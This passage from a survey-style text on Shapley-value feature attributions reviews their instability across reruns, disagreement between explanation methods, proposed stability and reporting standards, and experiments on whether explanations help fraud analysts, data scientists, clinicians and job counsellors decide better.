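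Hwang and colleagues used four main datasets: German Credit (988 cases), Diabetes (392), and ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 45,000 each). They trained five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a simple neural network, and the FT-Transformer, a more elaborate neural network for tables. They used 100 background cases, a number common in the official SHAP tutorials, and compared five runs in pairs, which gives ten pairs per prediction. They used separate random seeds for training and for choosing background cases, so they could vary either one alone.

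The top three features changed most often for the FT-Transformer. With randomly drawn background data, the change exceeded the researchers' threshold in 24% of pairs on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, but this fell to 32.0% with CTE, a method that selects background cases to represent the full data more closely. With random sampling, the top feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

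In another test, on heart-rhythm records with 278 features, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs. With a conditional estimator, the FT-Transformer's top feature on the Diabetes dataset still differed in 5.2% of pairs, compared with 7.1% with a marginal estimator.

On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background data, though not for every model. On the two large ones, redrawing the background data changed them more. With only a few hundred cases, it is easier for models to fit equally well while using the features differently. Rerunning SHAP on a single trained model can therefore miss the larger source of variation when the dataset is small.

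### How a distance can miss a new ranking

Researchers often measure stability by the distance between two lists of attributions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{m}(\phi_m-\phi'_m)^2}.$$

By this measure, the share of pairs beyond the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in the main comparison. In an example with six features, a small distance accompanies a large change in rank.

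| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| B | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| C | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| D | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| E | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| F | 0.040 | 0.050 |

The second run reverses the ranking and replaces all three top features, but no attribution moves by more than 0.01 and the distance is only 0.017. If instead only A changed, falling from 0.40 to 0.25, the ranking would stay the same, with A first, but the distance would be 0.15.

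The thresholds also affect the contrast between the two measures. Hwang and colleagues based them on random explanations. For rankings, they used a Mallows model to simulate pairs of rankings scattered around a common order. In this model, each pair of features in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. For distances, they used a Dirichlet distribution to calculate the typical distance between two random divisions of a total attribution of 0.4. They tried several settings for each and took the lowest result as the threshold.

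They measure change in the top three features by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of shared features to distinct features across both lists. Replacing one of the three leaves two shared features out of four, a distance of 0.5. This is the smallest possible change, and it exceeds the German Credit threshold of 0.298. The figures of 24% to 49% are therefore the percentages of pairs whose top three differed by at least one feature.

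The threshold for distance is far more lenient. For Give Me Some Credit, the researchers' formula sets it at about 0.125, but explanations with random background data differed from the full-data answer by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average. So much of the gap between 0% and 49% comes from where the two thresholds were set. The 42.9% figure for the leading feature is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a threshold.

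When two features with nearly equal attributions swap ranks, readers who see the amounts can tell that the change matters little, but readers who see only the ranking can't.

### More background data and stable background data

Using more background data reduces the variation between reruns. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of FT-Transformer pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600, which requires 16 times as many runs of the model. On Diabetes, the share fell to about zero when all 313 training cases were used.

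On German Credit, the top three still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks when all 790 training cases served as background data. The dataset's 16 features form 65,536 possible coalitions, of which the software used at most 1,024. Hwang and colleagues could not control this sampling, because the seed that should fix it has no effect when KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so they don't attribute all the variation between reruns to the background data. On the other three main datasets, KernelSHAP could cover every coalition, so the background cases are the likely cause of the variation there.

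K-Means produces stable attributions with less computation. It groups similar training cases into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as an artificial case in the background data. Every run summarises the same training data, so the centres and the attributions hardly change. But a model's output for a central case can differ from its average output for the cases in that cluster.

Suppose a cluster contains nine borrowers with no late payments and one with ten. The average is one late payment, which the version of K-Means in the study rounds to the nearest value found in the data, zero. If the model predicts a risk of 0.1 for no late payments and 0.6 for ten, the borrowers' average risk is 0.15, but the central case has a risk of 0.1 every time the calculation is repeated.

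For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features with K-Means differed from those with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random sampling. Results from random samples vary around the full-data result, while K-Means consistently estimates a slightly different quantity. Similar comparisons for the neural networks are less reliable because some full-data explanations came from separate runs in which the models' outputs did not match.

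A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues classed predictions as certain if the probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of certain predictions varied as much or more. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset had serious payment problems. A confident prediction of 2% is about five percentage points from the average, and the ten attributions must add up to that difference. They may all be small and close together, so a slight error can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the variation but did not test it separately.

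More computation can bring an estimate closer to the exact attribution for a given model, method and reference, but it can't determine which model, method or reference to choose. The counterexamples based on exact values would also still hold.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

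Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both explanations, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those with both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If one method's top three features are income, savings and age, in that order, and another's are savings, income and job, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

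"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

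For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

More computation would not have removed these disagreements. Krishna and colleagues either increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than usual. For COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions of the seven features.

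However, the methods measure different things. For the refused applicant's income, the gradient is +50 and the Shapley value is −24, and both are correct.

Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checking why methods disagree before drawing conclusions. The analyst first makes sure that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compares their value functions and references, and then estimates each method's sampling error with a larger computation. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if none of these explains the difference. Krishna and colleagues' results show that practitioners can't treat the methods as interchangeable, but they don't show that any particular method is wrong.

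### How practitioners chose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions, selected for their strong disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was available, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time.

About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Some simply said LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky here, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model may look wrong.

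Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no clear way to decide; and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. The sample is small, but these participants showed no sign of sharing a standard.

Measuring the match does not easily settle the matter, because researchers have proposed many ways to do it. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that having so many metrics still leaves users unsure how to proceed. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular metrics, so the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

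*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement does not prove that an explanation answers their question. In the proof of the impossibility theorem, all complete and linear methods with the same reference agree, yet the user still has to guess.

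### A score for stability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index, which measures how much an explanation changes when conditions change slightly. If *E*(*x*) is the original list of attributions and *E*(τ(*x*)) is the list after a small change τ, the average distance between them is the drift:

$$\Delta(x)=\mathrm{E}_{\tau}\bigl[d\bigl(E(x),E(\tau(x))\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}.$$

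An explanation that never changes scores 1 on the index, and the score approaches 0 as the drift grows. Separate versions of the index cover noise in the input, redundant features, retraining, shifts in the data, and successive points in time, so an analyst can see which kind of change disturbs an explanation.

The index can depend on the units. If the refused applicant's attributions drift by 2 points on the bank's scale of 0 to 100, the index is 1/3. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same drift would be 0.02 and the index would be 0.98. An analyst can avoid this by using a distance that doesn't depend on scale, but indices based on different distances are not comparable.

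In the version for redundant features, Sengupta and colleagues compare an explanation that includes a duplicated column with one that does not. To do this, they delete the second column's attribution instead of adding it to the first. In the earlier example with savings listed in pounds and euros, this would keep only +11.7 of the total of +23.3. A low score may therefore be partly due to the deletion.

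A stable explanation can also be inaccurate. A program that gave every applicant the same list would have no drift when the inputs changed, and would score 1 without explaining anyone's prediction. An accurate explanation must sometimes change sharply. If a model's score jumps when income passes 30, the attributions for incomes of 29.9 and 30.1 should differ. A change in the explanation after retraining may also be accurate, if the new model uses the features differently.

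Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to tests of accuracy. They report that statistical measures of dependence, such as mutual information, were more reliable than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But mutual information describes how closely a feature and the output are related across a whole dataset, so its greater stability is no reason to use it to explain individual predictions.

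Adebayo and colleagues designed a test that would detect the program with the fixed list. The analyst replaces the model's weights with random values and checks whether the attributions change substantially. If they don't, the attributions do not depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey recommend this test but stress that a method can pass it and still be uninformative.

### What to report

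Hwang and colleagues advise against presenting one SHAP run as the explanation. They recommend running it several times and summarizing the results in a table like Alice's, with the range of each feature's attribution and rank. They offer their rule of four runs out of five only as an illustration, not a tested safety standard. Such a summary reveals unstable rankings, but it doesn't reveal a poor choice of reference, because K-Means would produce narrow ranges even if its reference were poor.

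Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers the assumptions as well:

- the model, its training, and the exact output explained
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling of the results
- the reference distribution or baseline
- the value function, or the rule for altering inputs
- the path, or the way of selecting coalitions
- the axioms that the method does and does not satisfy
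- the sample size, random seeds and approximation error
- the result of a test with a randomised model or randomised training labels
- at least one measure of accuracy and one of stability
- the known problems likely to affect this use

For the refused applicant, the bank could state that it explained the score out of 100, used all 100 past applicants with the marginal reference, and calculated all four coalition values exactly. It should add that income and savings have a correlation of 0.6 in its records, so a conditional reference would give different numbers. Another analyst could then reproduce the attributions.

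The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It has no item for the decision the user faces or for how many other references the analyst tried, and both matter when someone chooses a comparison to suit a purpose. Disclosure also cannot guarantee an honest explanation, because whoever controls the model or the background data can make an attribution misleading.

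## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An attribution can be exact, stable and honestly reported without helping anyone make a better decision. To test whether it helps, researchers need to compare people who see a model's score and an explanation with people who see only the score. In an early test of SHAP, Lundberg and others (2018) asked five anaesthetists to judge patients' risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. The anaesthetists did better with a risk score and its SHAP explanation than with neither. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that they never saw the score on its own, so the whole improvement may have come from the score.

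### Eight kinds of Shapley value in one interface

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included the missing comparison and tested eight kinds of Shapley value in one study. Their 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, income, card fraud and two types of credit. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

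For each case, participants saw the model's score, how it ranked among other scores, and the person's or transaction's data. Most cases also came with an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

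Each participant worked under several conditions (a within-subjects design), so differences between people were unlikely to be mistaken for differences between explanations. The condition for each case was chosen at random. The layout stayed the same throughout, and participants did not know which kind of Shapley value they were seeing.

The researchers report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance of a correct decision means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise these odds to 4.5, a probability of about 82%, and a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. Confidence has three levels, so its ratio applies to the odds of choosing a higher level instead of a lower one.

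In the table, accuracy and confidence are relative to cases without an explanation. Clarity is relative to the average for cases with an explanation, because participants could rate it only in those cases. The statistical analysis allowed for differences in the dataset, the model, the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

| Variant | How it fills in an unknown feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
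|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero baseline | with zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| mean baseline | with the feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| uniform | with any value in a fixed range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| marginal | from past cases, keeping the unknown features of each case together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| joint-marginal | from past cases, drawing each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
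| conditional | from past cases with similar known values | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| counterfactual | from generated cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| filtered conditional | from past cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For conditional explanations, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.7 to 1.4. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be from about 67% to 81%. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a gain or loss of several percentage points is still possible.

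Explanations did not reliably save time either. The zero baseline made a typical review 16% longer, and the uniform variant made it 11% longer.

The size of the model's error had a much larger effect on participants' accuracy (odds ratio 0.19), and they were far more likely to be wrong when the model was. They may have followed the model's score, or the cases the model got wrong may have been hard for people too.

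Confidence rose most with conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations. If participants would have felt strongly confident about half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%. These three effects are too large to dismiss as chance results of testing eight variants. For the marginal and uniform variants, including ordinary marginal SHAP, the ratios are too close to 1 to establish any increase, so the results don't support the claim by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues that explanations consistently increased confidence.

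Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy fits that concern but does not prove it, because people who were underconfident at the start could become more confident without harm. A more direct test would check whether explanations made participants agree with the model more often when it was wrong.

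The rise in confidence is harder to interpret because participants saw quick estimates from trained models, not exact attributions. For most variants, the estimated leading feature matched the one from a long KernelSHAP calculation 80% to 90% of the time, but the match rate was only 63% for conditional attributions and 53% for counterfactual ones. The two variants that raised confidence most were therefore the most likely to show participants the wrong leading feature. Exact attributions might have affected participants differently.

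### The variant closest to rational Shapley values

The filtered conditional variant keeps only background cases with chosen outputs, so it resembles Watson's relevant subspace, the set of comparison cases that fits a user's question. In the bank example, it could compare the refused applicant with the 40 approved applicants, which gives attributions of −50 for income and 0 for savings. Participants found this variant confusing, with an odds ratio of 0.68 for clarity, although it ranked first on several scores that researchers compute to judge explanations.

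One of those scores is sparsity, which indicates whether a few features dominate the list. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so a lower number means a sparser list. The result is 1.33 for attributions of −24 and +11, and 1, the lowest possible score, for −50 and 0.

The variant also ranked first for contrast, which means that its attributions differed greatly between cases on opposite sides of the decision threshold. But it ranked last for stability under small changes to the input. These two results are closely related, because the researchers measure both with the same formula:

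$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{|f(x')-f(x)|+\delta}.$$

Contrast and stability are both measured by dividing the distance between two lists of attributions by the difference between the two outputs, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. For contrast, *x′* lies on the other side of the threshold, while for stability it is a slightly altered copy of *x*. A high ratio counts as good for contrast and bad for stability, so a method whose attributions change a lot for a given change in output tends to do well on the first and badly on the second.

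Selecting comparison cases by their outputs can cause such changes. Suppose the bank compares refused applicants with approved ones and approved applicants with refused ones. The refused applicant then gets −50 and 0, and an applicant with high income and high savings gets about +35 and +27. Their scores differ by 50 points, so the contrast is about 1.8. The standard comparison gives the first applicant −24 and +11 and the second +21 and +16, so the contrast is 0.9. But selecting cases by output would also give very different lists to two nearly identical applicants who scored 59 and 61, because the bank would compare them with different people.

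Participants rated this variant poorly, which is a reason for caution about context-sensitive methods but does not settle whether they are useful. The participants did not choose the comparison, and because they did not know which variant they were seeing, they could not tell which comparison the attributions were based on. Someone who sees zero for savings without knowing that the comparison is with approved applicants may conclude that savings don't affect the model's prediction.

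Participants also had to classify a case as a risk or not, whereas Ruth, in Watson's loan example, wanted to know what to change in her application. A comparison with successful applicants might help her but distract someone classifying cases. The experiment did not measure whether anyone could use the attributions to obtain a better outcome.

The experiment does count against the simpler proposal of switching to a contrastive reference without telling users or asking what they want to know. Counterfactual SHAP chooses the reference automatically in this way. The corresponding variant in the experiment raised users' confidence without measurably improving their accuracy, although the poor approximation weakens that evidence.

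A fair test of Watson's idea would let some participants choose a comparison group and tell the others only which group the researchers had chosen. All the participants would then propose a change to a refused application, and the researchers could run the model on the changed application to see whether it was approved.

### Computed scores and human ratings

Computed scores are easier to obtain than results from tests with people, so researchers often use them instead. To check whether this is justified, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the scores of individual explanations to predict participants' ratings, again allowing for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. None of the usual scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and participants tended to be less confident when the attributions were sparser.

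The average scores also failed to match participants' judgments. Insertion, a common score, measures how quickly the model becomes certain as features are added in order of importance. The joint-marginal and marginal variants tied for the lowest insertion score, 0.75, but participants found joint-marginal explanations the clearest. The zero baseline scored 0.88 on insertion and did best on the reverse test, which removes features, but participants rated it the most confusing.

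Every chart had four bars, however sparse the full list was. A sparse list produced one or two long bars and some very short ones, but participants still had four features to read. The result for sparsity therefore does not show that people prefer longer explanations. To find out whether shorter explanations are easier to use, researchers would have to vary the number of features on the screen.

Some of these scores were not designed to measure clarity. Insertion measures whether the ranking matches the model's behaviour, and a clear explanation can still misrepresent that behaviour. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues still recommend such scores for finding faults in an attribution method, but not as a substitute for testing it on users. No variant reliably changed accuracy, so their data can't show whether any computed score predicts better decisions.

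Simplified tests with people can mislead in a similar way. In a common one, called forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output. In practice, a fraud analyst has to judge the transaction rather than predict the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others, who found that neither success at forward simulation nor people's own ratings of explanations predicted how well the explanations helped people with a real decision.

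### Earlier tests with fraud analysts

The 2026 study followed two smaller experiments that used only professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review real payments to an online retailer. The researchers selected only transactions that the retailer's model was unsure about. Half of these were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

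The analysts first saw 200 transactions without help from the model, then 200 with its score. After that they saw 300 with explanations from each of three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works only on tree models. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions.

| Information | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
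| data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but none of the explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, which contradicts the results Jesus and colleagues report. The analysts also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the apparent gain.

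Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but in a more realistic setting. They kept the actual fraud rate among uncertain transactions, about 15%, and used 500 transactions for each condition. Analysts could now refer a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work. In two extra conditions, which served as placebos, the "explanation" listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

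With a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst could approve everything and be right about 85% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of success. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated how much revenue each decision would cost the retailer. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, and that refusing a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 is made up of 0.5 for the chance of losing the sale and 0.3 for the chance of losing the customer's future business. They calculated the total loss as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

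| Information | Revenue lost | Average time | Fraud caught | Referred to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 1.2% |
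| with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score again saved time, and in this experiment it also raised accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%. None of the explanations significantly reduced the loss of revenue compared with the score alone, and the analysts did about as well with random features as with SHAP. They caught a smaller share of fraud with explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the difference between SHAP and the score alone was about eight transactions, which was not significant.

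SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision. About six of those seconds come from the ten extra minutes the researchers counted for each referral. The order of the methods could also explain some of the difference in speed between SHAP and the placebos. SHAP was the first explanation method the analysts used, and random features came near the end, when the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

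Explanations still affected the analysts' confidence. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Only the increases for LIME and TreeInterpreter were significant. Random and irrelevant features produced no such increase, and the analysts rated their information quality very low. So the analysts could tell real explanations from meaningless ones, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

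Together, the fraud experiments give little reason to expect a general-purpose attribution to improve an expert's decisions about uncertain transactions. They are weaker evidence about other uses. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and explanations may help least in the cases where the model is least certain. Unlike at work, the analysts also received no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following.

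In interviews afterwards, the analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features related to their team's past decisions and how accurate the explanations had been for earlier transactions. Attributions do not provide this information. One analyst stopped using explanations that did not fit with experience, while another carefully checked them against the data.

### How data scientists read the plots

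Data scientists use attributions to look for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether this works. They planted several faults in census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and asked 11 data scientists at a technology company to explore the data and a trained model. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature, so plots of these functions show the whole model.

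One of the planted faults replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. This created a sudden jump in predicted income at 38, but only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. Three noticed that two columns both recorded education. The exercise covered six issues, including whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and participants identified 2.5 of them on average. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

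One participant compared the plot with the data and wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The two agreed because both reflected the fault planted in the data. SHAP had correctly described what the model learned from that data, but the participant took the agreement as evidence that the data were sound.

The researchers gave every participant a tutorial, but some still struggled to work out what the numbers on the plots meant. Others trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available, even though they did not fully understand its values.

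Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal plots. For the rest, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

The altered plots made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But few expressed any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and the altered plots did not significantly change participants' ratings of the model's readiness for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. More experienced participants were less inclined to accept the nonsensical explanations.

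Participants who used the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than those who used SHAP, and they found the task less demanding. The experiment shows that a correct attribution can mislead a trained reader who misunderstands the display. It does not establish that Shapley values themselves are hard to understand, because the two groups saw different types of plot for different models.

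Other experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond these two tools. Kaur and colleagues report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that giving people too much information about how a model works can lead them to follow its mistakes. This behavior is more direct evidence of over-reliance than a rise in confidence is. Kaur and colleagues (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners or members of the public misused or over-trusted explanation tools.

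### Tests with clinicians

Medical studies have found more favourable reactions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited nurses and physicians for *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, and 39 completed the study. The model predicted which hospital patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For five patients, participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule listing conditions that were enough for the prediction. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, not SHAP.

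All three types of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their sense that they understood it, and attributions had the strongest effects. Participants also ranked the five features they considered most important before and after each explanation, so the researchers could check whether it changed their thinking without relying only on self-reports. Attributions also had the most influence on these rankings.

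These results show that clinicians value attributions, but not that attributions help them treat patients. The study did not measure the accuracy of diagnoses or decisions. The model classed all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study could not show whether explanations made people trust a wrong prediction. A change in someone's ranking shows that the explanation had an effect, but the new ranking may not be better.

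The attributions may also have had more influence partly because they were presented with more features. The chart showed the five features with the largest attributions, plus any others that appeared in the patient's counterfactual or rule, five to seven in total. The counterfactuals showed three to five.

Some clinicians want more than one type of explanation. Nearly half of the participants in the study by Brown and colleagues preferred to see several types together. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular staff interviewed liked SHAP for a quick overview but wanted counterfactuals when a prediction seemed uncertain. These preferences support fitting the explanation to the situation, but they are weak evidence that doing so improves decisions.

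People's roles also affect what they look for in an explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a test of one SHAP-based system with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers cared most about understanding the model, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made medical sense. These aims conflict when a model has learned something medically false.

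Small samples limit some of this work. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two alternatives for explaining predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, but involved only ten clinicians. The researchers warn against generalising their findings to other specialties or settings.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital study of a system that assigned nurses' shifts and used SHAP to explain the assignments. Nurses who looked at the explanations more often were more satisfied (*r* = 0.456), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The researchers did not check whether anyone understood the explanations correctly.

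The counterfactuals in the study by Brown and colleagues come closest to a test of recourse, because they show what would have to change for the model to predict a lower risk. Participants judged the counterfactuals but did not choose a treatment. One counterfactual combined a lower heart rate and slower breathing with a lower concentration of delivered oxygen. In the data, patients who receive less oxygen are usually healthier, so the model predicts a lower risk for them. A clinician who took the explanation literally and reduced the oxygen of a patient who needed it could cause the deterioration that the model predicts.

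## Interviews, field studies and legal rulings on what explanations are for

In the experiments, researchers chose who would see an explanation. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* to find out who sees explanations in ordinary work. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations used them.

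In these interviews, feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common attribution. The main audience was the engineers who built the models, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. People affected by the decisions rarely saw an explanation. The interviews are now several years old, and most of the organisations using explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, so the findings may not describe industry today.

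One company in the study explained credit-risk models for lenders. Before a model's launch, the lender's risk analysts checked its Shapley values to see whether it relied on the features a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the values to tell people what had gone into a decision. The company converted each attribution into a percentage, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age".

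The refused applicant's attributions of −24 and +11 would become 69% for income and 31% for savings. If the bank compared the applicant with approved applicants only, income would account for 100%. A customer who hears one of these percentages cannot tell that it depends on the comparison group, or that it describes the score rather than the refusal.

The data scientists who didn't have explanation tools hoped such tools would help them find out why a model did badly on certain cases, notice when incoming data changed, pass internal audits and answer customers' complaints. Financial firms also wanted to know whether a small change in an input could cause a large change in the output. Shapley values don't measure this, but the firms could test it by running the model a few more times.

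Several obstacles kept explanations from reaching customers. Organisations judged explanations against their own experts' views, and the two often differed, partly because models had learned accidental correlations. Some explanations took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation, and that for some, providing one had become a formality. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* similarly criticises researchers for producing many methods without clear uses or evidence that they help in practice.

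Loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators received attributions that their organisations had evaluated by completeness. Completeness is a weak check because the marginal, conditional and causal attributions for the refused applicant all pass it, each set summing to −13.

### Job counsellors and a disputed feature

Some later studies followed people who used explanations in their jobs. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports a field intervention in which explanations slightly raised confidence in the final decision and had a negligible effect on its quality. The controlled experiments found much the same.

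An average effect near zero can hide harm in particular cases. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must judge whether each newly registered person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. Between October 2019 and June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high. At three of the centres, the 79 counsellors also saw six features selected by SHAP, while the 77 counsellors at the other three did not. All the counsellors could overrule the model, and the researchers later checked which jobseekers had stayed unemployed.

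Wan and colleagues first looked for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed. In the control group, counsellors tended to lower the risk rating of people with a college education, whereas the model tended to rate them as higher risk. The researchers inferred the counsellors' belief from these changes, without asking them about it.

They then analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. Counsellors who saw the SHAP list were less accurate than the control group, by 3.5 percentage points when the list left out college education and by about 14 points when the list included it. The comparison is fair because the researchers worked out which features the control group's counsellors would have seen.

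Most of the additional loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model. In the control group, for cases where the list would have included college education, overruled ratings were right 15.6 percentage points less often than ratings the counsellors kept. Among counsellors who saw the list, the difference was 27.5 points. Seeing college education on the list also made counsellors more confident when they kept the model's rating and less confident when they changed it.

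Wan and colleagues think the disputed feature drew attention away from other relevant facts. Their results fit that account, but they did not measure attention. Each group had only three centres, so local differences in how counsellors treated graduates could explain part of the effect. The Covid-19 pandemic also began during the study and may have changed who remained unemployed. Wan and colleagues accept that in other conditions the counsellors' belief might have been right and the model wrong.

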